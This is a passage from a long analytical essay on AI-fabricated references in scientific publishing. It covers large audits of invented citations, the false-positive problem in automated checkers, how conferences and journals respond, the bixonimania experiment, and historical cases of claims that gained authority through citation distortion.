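Even a perfect count of these references would not show whether anyone builds on them. If the clutter view is right, few projects, grants or guidelines should exist because of an invented result. But a lab that loses two months to a phantom paper has little reason to report it, so a shortage of known cases would be only weak evidence that they are rare.

People also disagree about whether research agents notice bad evidence. Builders hope that an agent can audit its own sources, or another agent's. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah suspect that agents trust almost anything that looks like a scientific dataset. It is hard to tell from the outside, because an agent that gives the right answer may have found it by analyzing the data, or may have remembered it from training and run an analysis that had no effect on the answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues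 that no evaluation of a single run can distinguish the two, because it can't show what the agent would have answered if the data had been different. The paper proposes running the agent again on altered data for which the correct response is known, and checking whether its answer changes as it should. It also identifies another failure, which it calls "noticing without acting".

The argument about saved effort largely depends on whether assistants can recognize what is new. An assistant that finds forgotten work prevents phantom research programs, but if it misses that work and reports that nobody has tried the idea, it may do more harm than having no assistant, because the scientist now has what looks like evidence of a gap. Provenance helps less here than elsewhere. Software can attach a source to "vibration speeds regrowth" and check it, but "nobody has tried this" has no source, only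 a list of searches that found nothing. Meng and colleagues specify the evidence for four types of claim (citations, numbers, methods and conclusions), and claims of novelty are not among them.

Finally, they disagree about whether checks can ever be enough. That depends partly on how the checks are designed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) warns that a number in an AI-written paper may appear in the agent's files but come from a different experiment. A checker should therefore identify which run produced the number, and send cases it cannot verify to a person instead of treating them as misconduct.

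Fa and Culjak (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*: an agent that writes software can run the program and see it fail, but one that analyzes biological data gets no such signal, and each further analysis adds another plausible explanation. They gave two agents the same US health survey, asking one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no connection. Both agents were limited to defensible methods, and both succeeded. Even a flawless record of where each result came from would not show which to believe. Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort trying to disprove their own claims, and want scientists to treat the output as hypotheses until an experiment has tested it.

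The last obstacle is getting people to use the checks. Safeguards inside an AI scientist system don't protect a postdoc who asks an ordinary chatbot for ideas. ThePrint quotes Topaz on fabricated references: "The tools exist. The barrier is institutional, not technological." Hosseini would presumably agree about invented references, but he thinks tools to catch miscitations do not exist yet.

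## How many invented references reach the scientific record

In May 2026, two teams published audits of invented references, each covering about 2.5 million papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four repositories took in 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Maxim Topaz's team found 4,046 in biomedical papers spanning just over three years. The totals differ so much mainly because the teams counted differently.

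### An estimate from 111 million references

To estimate the total number of invented references, Zhao and colleagues used a method that doesn't require deciding whether any particular reference is fake. They took reference lists from arXiv, which holds preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which holds biology preprints; SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities; and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. Their software looked up every title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for those on Google Scholar.

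Many real references fail such a search because the databases don't cover the journal or the software misreads the formatting. The share that failed was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took it as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as invented. If 5 references in 1,000 failed before ChatGPT and 8 in 1,000 fail now, the estimate would be 3 in 1,000, although nobody could tell which 3 of the 8 were fake.

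| Repository | Papers examined | References examined | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 (for the whole archive) |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total because it is so large. The figure of 146,932 is based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

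The excess seems to come from language models. Subfields of arXiv with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI. The steepest rise, however, began only in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz, whose audit shows the same turning point, attributed the lag to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually spends between submission and publication, in an interview with 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints skip most of this delay and their rate of invented references turned upward at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools had also changed by then, with search features and research assistants that produce citations automatically.

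The method's main weakness is that it assumes ordinary failures stayed at their old level. If authors now cite more material that the databases don't cover, or if the databases don't yet include the newest papers, some of the excess consists of real works. The Google Scholar search should remove many of these. The method also misses some invented references, because the team looked only for titles that don't exist, and a real title with invented co-authors would usually go undetected. Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is very likely too low.

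### Who cites them and who gets the credit

People who cite invented work tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues compared the last authors, often the most senior, on papers containing unmatched references with those on other papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, the first group had published about 62% less than the comparison group on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, as their output relative to the comparison group had nearly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. People who wrote alone or in small teams also had higher rates of unmatched references.

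Many of the people named in these references don't exist either. On arXiv, their names were 22% less likely to match any researcher than names in real references. Names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Men's names were somewhat overrepresented. The postdoc in the zebrafish example trusted a fake paper because she knew the name on it, and that apparently would be common.

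The real references in the same papers also leaned toward well-known authors. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they can't tell which references came from a chatbot. But if many did, AI assistants may be steering scientists toward the work of famous groups even when every paper they recommend exists, and counting fake references would not detect this.

### A case-by-case count in biomedicine

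Topaz began his audit after he nearly published an invented reference himself. He told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that such tools make up references, had checked every one. The journal's editor still found one that the chatbot had invented.

His team examined 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the software checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, which links to a record in the main biomedical database. When the record didn't match the citation, the software searched four databases for the cited work. The team recorded a reference error if the work was in any of them and a fabrication if it was in none. A language model did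 some of the screening, and people checked a sample of the results.

In 2023, 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 246 had three or more fabricated references and the rest had one or two.

Review articles, which summarize a field for other scientists, had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers. Topaz told 林 that the figures were 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, but these fit the audit's totals only if they count papers with at least one fabricated reference. Part of the difference may arise because reviews cite more works, as Topaz pointed out, so each has more chances to include a fake.

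The audit can't show who or what invented the references. Practical Neurology lists uncritical use of AI as one possible cause, alongside deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell places on the author list. Topaz described a cluster of 11 papers that would fit a paper mill. The same two names appeared on all 11, which were published in one journal within a year. The papers covered several unrelated subjects and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

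### Why false alarms matter so much

Topaz told 林 that the hardest technical problem was false alarms. Only about 1 in 24,000 of the references his team checked turned out to be fabricated. Suppose a checker caught every one of these but also wrongly flagged 1 real reference in 1,000, which sounds like a good error rate. It would flag about 97,100 real references along with the 4,046 fakes, and the share of correct flags would be

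$$\frac{4{,}046}{4{,}046 + 97{,}100} \approx 4\%$$

Anyone checking the flagged references by hand would review 24 real papers for every fake. Topaz reported that his team's final system was 91% accurate. If that means 91% of the references it labeled fabricated really were, it mislabeled about 364 real references, or 1 in every 267,000.

Five publicly available checkers tested in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) had false-alarm rates hundreds of times higher than in the example above. The test used 104 references, and the checkers wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones (28% to 75%). The checker with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the 33 bad references, while the one that missed only one bad reference flagged 36 sound ones. The test was small, since the references came from just three documents, and some of the bad references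 were real works with wrong details.

An audit that relies on such software can be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) after a reader's question. The original software had read the citations from PDF files, where the space after an identifier often disappears. It then treated the next few words as part of the identifier, found no match and recorded a phantom. İlter repeated the audit in November, using the papers' source files and a lot of checking by hand, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms.

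The 13 real cases were also hard to catch automatically. Nine mixed details of a genuine work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine included the genuine work's identifier, so a program that only checked whether the identifier worked would have missed them.

Zhao and colleagues also extracted many of their arXiv references from PDFs, but their method is less vulnerable to this problem. If the software garbles the same share of references every year, subtracting the failure rate from earlier years removes the error. Their rate for arXiv, 0.39%, is still well above İlter's 0.14%. I wouldn't give the difference much weight, since 11 of İlter's 13 cases came from two papers, and one more such paper in the sample could have changed the rate considerably.

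### Where the twentyfold gap comes from

The two audits overlap in biomedicine, but Zhao and colleagues give a share of references while Topaz's team gives a rate per 10,000 papers. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. His team checked about 39.3 references per paper on average, so

$$\frac{51.3}{10{,}000 \times 39.3} \approx 0.013\%$$

Zhao and colleagues put the rate for PubMed Central at 0.27%, about 21 times Topaz's rate for the last quarter. But their figure is for August, when Topaz's rate was probably lower. It is 34 times Topaz's average for all of 2025, which was about 0.008%. A fair ratio is probably between 21 and 34.

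Much of the gap could come from the references that Topaz's team left out. Of the 125.6 million references in the papers it audited, the team didn't check 28.5 million that had no usable identifier. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can have an identifier only if a person or a program attached the wrong one. A commenter under the Retraction Watch article on the audit suspects that publishers' matching software does this, and that the most blatant fakes are among the references without identifiers. If a little over 1% of those were invented, they would account for the whole gap. The commenter also searched for reference lists that name both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors and found more than 300 suspicious articles, including one in a materials science journal with at least nine fake references. The audit couldn't have found those nine because PubMed doesn't index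 that journal.

The precautions against false alarms must also have made Topaz's team miss some fabricated references. Nobody knows how many, because the team estimated only how often its flags were right. Zhao and colleagues' figure, by contrast, would be too high if they counted any real works in the excess.

A third count falls between the other two in the share of papers affected. Nature's reporters worked with the reference-checking company Grounded AI for Naddaf and Quill's news feature, *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026). According to a summary in The Slop, *tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that dont exist*, 65 of just over 4,000 publications from five large publishers had at least one confirmed invalid reference. That is about 1.6%, or seven times Topaz's rate for 2025. If the rate held for all 7 million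 publications from that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. Part of the difference is real, because the sample wasn't limited to biomedicine and other fields have higher rates. Even so, it seems safest to treat Topaz's count as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the truth, though with more room for error.

### Computer science and the newest models

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and several groups have searched the proceedings for invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) analyzed every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of these were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. Nature reports that the share of papers with invented references rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to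 2.6% in 2025, apparently based on the same analysis. It also reports an estimate of 2% to 6% for four other conferences, but that estimate includes references with reworded titles, some of which may point to real papers.

The highest figure is for 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports that Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabricated references in roughly one in twenty of these papers. Some of those references may be real, since an automatic verifier can give a real but poorly indexed reference the same score as a fake.

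*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a more cautious September audit of computing education, combined software with checks by hand and found that most suspicious references were real works with mismatched details. It confirmed 30 fabricated references, all in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most were in the 2026 proceedings of the SIGCSE TS conference, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one. That rate is close to the figures for other computer science conferences, which makes it less likely that those figures are mostly false alarms.

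Newer models may add fewer invented references to the record. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 test and found that recent models rarely invent references, although some still do. Topaz and colleagues measured 35.3% for models from 2026, but on a very different task. Queen and Zou asked for short literature reviews, in which a model can choose papers it knows well instead of having to supply one particular missing reference. People also keep using old models and old drafts, so any improvement will take time to reach journals. Topaz's monthly counts were still rising in early 2026.

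### What stops an invented reference

arXiv's moderators screen submissions with the help of software, but they don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators therefore turn away a disproportionate share of the invented references, probably because papers that contain them tend to have other faults. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, so 78.8% of the invented references still get through.

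Peer review doesn't seem to catch many of the rest. Zhao and colleagues estimated a survival rate of 85.3% from 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, so the estimate leaves out manuscripts that editors rejected. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend among the other 80%.

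Conferences that looked for fake references found them. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had announced that it would treat invented references as a breach of its code of ethics and reject papers containing them without further review. GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 300 of about 20,000 submissions to the 2026 conference and published a confirmed invented reference from each of 50 papers. Some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10 from reviewers who evidently hadn't noticed. GPTZero expected to find hundreds of such papers in total. Extrapolating from 50 in 300 would give more than 3,000, so the 300 were probably not a random sample.

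The organizers then ran their own check, which ICLR (2026) describes in a retrospective. Software extracted the references and compared them with several databases and a web search. The software had a "significant false positive rate", flagging, for instance, real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English. The senior reviewers who oversee each paper went through the flags first, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. Authors could appeal. ICLR doesn't say how many papers it rejected for fake references, but it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural and content violations of all kinds. At most 4% of submissions were therefore rejected for confirmed fake references, not counting any papers that their authors withdrew first.

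The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the final versions of papers that had already passed peer review and been accepted for its 2026 conference. ACL reports that software and human experts found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 papers, and that it then rejected all of those papers.

Sanctions are another approach. In 2026, arXiv threatened authors with a one-year ban for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references, that nobody had checked a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. As the headline suggests, some people doubt that the rule can be enforced. A ban only deters people if someone finds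 the fakes, and the high bar for evidence will protect some careless authors as well as honest ones flagged by faulty checkers.

Journals respond less uniformly. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with problematic references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are problematic or the problem seriously affects the paper. PLOS was still looking into automatic screening. The *Science* journals already use automated checks and said they had found no fake references in their published papers (李 and 梅, *谁的锅？*, 2026).

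### After publication

Journals sometimes retract these papers. In July 2026, *PNAS* withdrew a commentary on the aging brain nine months after publishing it. Its authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the output. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, and the paper also contained an AI-generated figure, against the journal's rules. 李 and 梅 describe two earlier cases. A population journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong after two months, and in May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted one on biased algorithms after also finding signs of manipulated peer review.

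When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the papers with invented references, or 1.6%. Their inaction is partly excusable, because many of the papers were only months old and nobody may have told the publishers about the fakes.

But journals don't always act on a fake reference they know about. In November 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper that cited a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found the paper unchanged twelve months later. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an editorial on academic freedom in which two editors of a higher education journal themselves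 cited several works that don't exist.

### From fake references to misdirected research

A fake reference can have real evidence behind it, and the *PNAS* case may be an example. If the authors' account is right, they started from identifiers of papers that existed, and Copilot replaced the details with invented ones. Readers couldn't find the sources, but the authors had based their argument on something real. The zebrafish researcher in the earlier example had no source at all. An audit would count her one fake reference the same way as each of theirs, because neither audit team recorded what a reference was for, which was Hosseini's complaint about Topaz's team.

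So the total is a poor measure of how much research is misdirected. Zhao and colleagues estimated roughly 147,000 invented references for 2025. If 1 in 100 of those was the reason for doing the work, almost 1,500 research projects that year would have had no real basis. If the share was 1 in 10,000, there would have been about 15. Neither audit provides evidence for one share over the other.

The audits are better evidence of whether scientists open the papers they cite, which is their first defense against a phantom research program. Except in cases like the one in *PNAS*, where software garbled a real source, an invented reference in print means that no author opened the cited work before publication. This now happens often enough, especially in computer science and among inexperienced authors, that it would be unwise to assume somebody has read the paper behind a new project.

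Publishers could also reduce the number of invented references in published papers without preventing any misdirected research. They check references when a manuscript arrives, after the researchers have chosen their question, spent the money and run the experiments. If their software finds a fake, the researchers can delete it or cite something else.

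## Whether scientists build on sources that are invented or false

An invented reference can influence research because scientists can repeat a claim, believe it and choose a project because of it without opening the paper it came from. The best argument for treating such references as clutter is that nobody can repeat or extend an experiment that exists only as a title, but that argument covers only methods and data. People relied on claims from papers they hadn't opened long before chatbots, so older cases are as useful here as new ones.

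### A disease that came with warnings

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could follow from a passing mention on the web to a chatbot's diagnosis. Her team published two blog posts and uploaded two fake papers to a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

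The team filled the papers with warnings that they were fake. The supposed skin condition is called bixonimania, but doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, never for skin conditions. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and the university on the title page does not exist. At least one of the papers included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomized trial that recruited "fifty made-up individuals" with money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, which it credits for "work in advanced trickery".

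Even without the jokes, a specialist could have seen that something was wrong. The trial's "blue light" has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. Some participants have skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. The reference list includes two papers on bixonimania from 2023, the year before the team introduced the disease.

Chatbots still described bixonimania as a real condition. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about blue light and eyelid color. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, and suggested bixonimania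 only after she ruled those out.

The first blog post appeared in mid-March and the first preprint on 26 April. Developers rarely train and release a model that quickly, so the April answers probably came from live web searches. This fits the earlier argument that invented material reaches scientists sooner through search tools than through training data.

The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 people with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, against 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The researchers conclude that long screen time contributes to the condition. In the next sentence, they introduce bixonimania as "an emerging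 form" of it linked to blue light and say that research on the mechanism "is underway", although the second preprint had only called for such research.

The paper appeared in *Cureus* in November 2024, and the journal retracted it on 30 March 2026. The second preprint, listed under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), had been online for 23 months when the preprint server withdrew it on 10 April, three days after *Nature* reported on the experiment.

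Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation in *Cureus* made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now used the name. She gave no measurements to support this, but the zebrafish example ends with the same feedback loop.

Bixonimania did not prompt the *Cureus* study, however, since Banchhor and colleagues began collecting data in January 2023, 14 months before the first blog post about it. The fake disease makes their interpretation of screen time look a little more plausible, but their measurements would be the same without it.

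The experiment didn't test a non-existent paper either, since the preprints were online. But that makes the result more worrying, because anyone who opened one would have seen the warnings. If authors, reviewers and editors don't open a source that is easy to access, they may not notice when a cited source doesn't exist. It is unclear how often this happens. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other papers that cited the disease, but those rejections would have left no public trace.

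Human authors can also deliberately publish an invented disease in a journal. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a "rare case report" of a man with his heart in his abdomen. The authors had plagiarized it from a decade-old April Fools' joke, and *Medicine* published it as a real case. The journal later retracted it, along with five other papers by the same authors.

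Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers that each have at least one author from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. The citations don't establish that the guidelines would be different without the papers, and the audits of invented references have the same limitation.

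### Entries with no paper behind them

Searching for a title may be becoming a less reliable way to catch fake references, because Google Scholar now lists some of them. Zhao and colleagues audited references in four repositories and counted those that matched no real publication but already appeared on Google Scholar as references in other papers. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four repositories.

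Some of this is probably copying. Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely produce the same fake reference twice, so when two papers share one, the later paper's author or a search tool may well have taken it from the earlier paper. But a preprint and its journal version usually share a reference list, as do some papers by the same team, so a fake could be listed twice without misleading anyone new. To separate these cases, someone would have to check who cites each fake and whether the authors overlap.

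The cause would make no difference to the postdoc in the zebrafish example. If she had searched Google Scholar for the title of the 2023 paper, she might have found an entry with the right author and a citation or two. Such entries have no abstract or full text, but neither do the entries for many real older works.

### How a claim about a muscle disease gained authority

The most detailed study of how scientists come to believe a poorly supported claim predates chatbots by more than a decade. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. At least 200 articles had presented this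 as likely or as established fact.

Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers indexed in PubMed that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations supporting their statements about it. A colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

The claim's authority rested on four experimental papers from a single laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none counted how many muscle fibres were affected. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and showed that the molecules also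 appear in other muscle diseases.

Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary data. Authors simply stopped mentioning it, and Greenberg gave names to this and several other ways in which citations had distorted the evidence:

| Distortion | How it works | What Greenberg found |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors cite supportive data and leave out contrary data | The four supportive papers received 94% of 214 citations, the six critical ones 6% |
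| Diversion | Authors cite a paper but change what its results mean | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients |
| Amplification | Authors cite papers that contain no data on the claim | 63% of all citation paths ran through one review article |
| Transmutation | A hypothesis turns into a fact as authors cite it | One paper stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage, citing a paper that had only suggested it |
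| Dead-end citation | The cited paper doesn't address the claim at all | 9 of 37 citations for the claim that the deposits come first |
| Back door | Authors cite abstracts as if they were full papers | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply much faster than evidence. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, there are $10 \times 4 = 40$ two-step paths from those papers to the data, although nobody has done a new experiment. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. The three citations that misrepresented the study of five patients led to 7,848 supportive paths within ten years.

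Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every author who made a supportive claim had acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities in the network. Greenberg concludes that a fair reading would have left belief in the claim evenly balanced, not that the claim is false. He studied only one claim, and classifying citations as supportive or critical takes some judgment, but the imbalance is so large that reclassifying a few citations would hardly change it.

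Researchers also used the claim in 17 papers to justify animal or cell experiments as models of inclusion body myositis. Of their 32 citations to the original data, 31 were to the four papers that supported the claim. The data they left out suggest that these experiments model inclusion body myositis no better than any other disease in which muscle regenerates.

Greenberg then used the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain research proposals that the National Institutes of Health had funded. He found the same distortions, which some applicants had used to justify their requests for money. This is the closest documented parallel to the funded zebrafish project, because the distorted citations helped make the case for the research. The study covered only proposals that won funding, so it can't show how often reviewers noticed the problem and rejected an application.

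### Other claims that grew by citation

Other literatures show similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's method to surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Starting from the citation lists of 51 follow-up studies, it found that authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, and it found only two citations to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found a milder bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers that reported harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that didn't.

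A claim about how often physicians die by suicide comes closer to an invented reference. *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications”* discusses a study that traced the claim back through the papers that repeat it and found no primary source. Each chain of citations ended in a paper that cited nothing for the claim, did not appear to make it, or was inaccessible. The claim may still be true, and may once have had good data behind it. But the researchers who repeated it couldn't have checked it by following the citations, just as they couldn't have if a chatbot had made it up.

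### A field that followed weak leads

Research on genes and depression is a larger example, though citation was not the main problem there. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene because of its known role in the body and test whether people with depression carry a particular variant more often than other people do. The gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on, was an obvious choice. By 2013, a search for genetic association studies of major depression returned more than 1,500 results, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, many several times, with few robust findings.

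The samples were too small. One meta-analysis of the serotonin transporter gene pooled 39 studies with 6,836 patients, or about 175 per study, and found that the variant raised the odds of depression by only 9%. By the review's calculation, researchers would need about 9,600 patients, and an even larger comparison group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A study of 175 patients could hardly have detected it, so a significant result from one was probably either a false positive or a large overestimate. Other researchers then followed up the published effect, usually in another small sample.

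Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people to test the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression. They concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the reported associations were probably false positives. Richard Border, the lead author, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that attempts to find a handful of genes that determine depression are "doomed to fail". Matthew Keller, the senior author, stressed that depression is heritable, but through very many variants with tiny effects.

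By then, most geneticists could scan the whole genome in large samples without choosing a gene first, but some researchers kept studying candidate genes. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, a 2021 study from Pakistan, found no association for any of its six genes and still recommended studying them in more detail. As late as June 2026, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviewed studies of whether single genes change the effect of exercise on depression, while acknowledging that a large and reliable effect of this kind is statistically unlikely. That caution is sensible, but the review also suggests that a hypothesis can still be studied long after most of the evidence for it has gone.

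These studies weren't phantom research in the strict sense, because the earlier papers existed and did report the associations. Their results were wrong for ordinary statistical reasons. The case is therefore useful for seeing what scientists do with a weak lead once it is in print. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* describes the 18 genes as common subjects of study over three decades. During that time, a great many laboratories got conflicting results but kept using the approach.

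### How often people misquote real papers

Greenberg and the geneticists looked at unusual cases, but studies of ordinary citations suggest that the underlying habit is common. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports that Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2%, the cited article did not support the claim at all. Another 11.1% relied on one interpretation of an article that could also be read in other ways, including as support for the opposite point.

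For medicine, Resnik and Hosseini cite a rate of almost 17%. CIDRAP quotes the *Lancet* audit team as saying that about one in four references in medical articles contains errors. The figures may not measure the same thing, since "errors" could include a wrong page number as well as a wrong claim. In *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas count only errors of content, the ones that can mislead a reader about the evidence.

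Even the lowest of these rates is far above the rate of invented references. The ecology figure is about 27 times the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. The fields and methods differ, so the ratio is very rough, but it supports Hosseini's view that invented references are the smaller problem. AI also can't be the only cause of miscitation, because people wrote the ecology papers long before language models could have helped them.

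Small error rates add up when authors rely on one another instead of going back to the original. Suppose a claim passes through five papers, each of whose authors read only the one before, and each citation has a 7.2% chance of not supporting the claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five citations fails is

$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^5 \approx 31\%$$

The last author in the chain might have read the fourth paper carefully and quoted it correctly. The review articles Greenberg studied were links in similar chains, and thousands of citation paths ran through a few papers that contained no data.

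### What carries over to AI errors

In both the human cases and those involving AI errors, authors cite papers that they haven't read or have read carelessly, and readers take the number of citations as a sign that somebody has checked. Both habits can occur whether or not the original paper exists. Seventeen papers justified animal and cell models with one-sided citations to four weak studies, so it isn't safe to assume that scientists would always notice that a cited study doesn't exist.

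In other respects, invented papers are less alarming than the β amyloid claim. Anyone who tries to open an invented paper will find that it doesn't exist, whereas the four papers on β amyloid were real, and sceptics and supporters could argue over them. An invented paper also has nobody to defend it, at least until a laboratory has spent money on the idea. The amyloid claim was backed by a group of researchers who wrote the reviews that carried 95% of the citation paths.

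Most invented papers will also never collect many citations if models seldom make up the same one twice. The four papers in Greenberg's study became authorities because hundreds of authors cited them. But a model could give many users the same false claim and attach a different invented paper each time. To somebody who reads only reference lists, several independent studies would then seem to support the claim. Topaz and colleagues compared the invented papers but not the claims attached to them, so their result doesn't rule this out.

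The other difference is speed. Support for the amyloid claim took about a decade, and a few influential reviews, to grow to the size that Greenberg measured. A deep research agent can write a review in minutes, and anyone can post it online. An agent might also help by following a chain of citations back to the data more persistently than most people would, though it may not recognize that the data are bad.

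No project in these cases, including bixonimania, began because an AI system made up a finding. People invented bixonimania, and the *Cureus* study was already under way. The claims about amyloid and depression came from real laboratories. Neither large audit of invented references looked for such a project. The cases make it plausible that a phantom research program could start from a finding invented by AI and last for years, but they aren't evidence that one has.

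### What evidence would settle it

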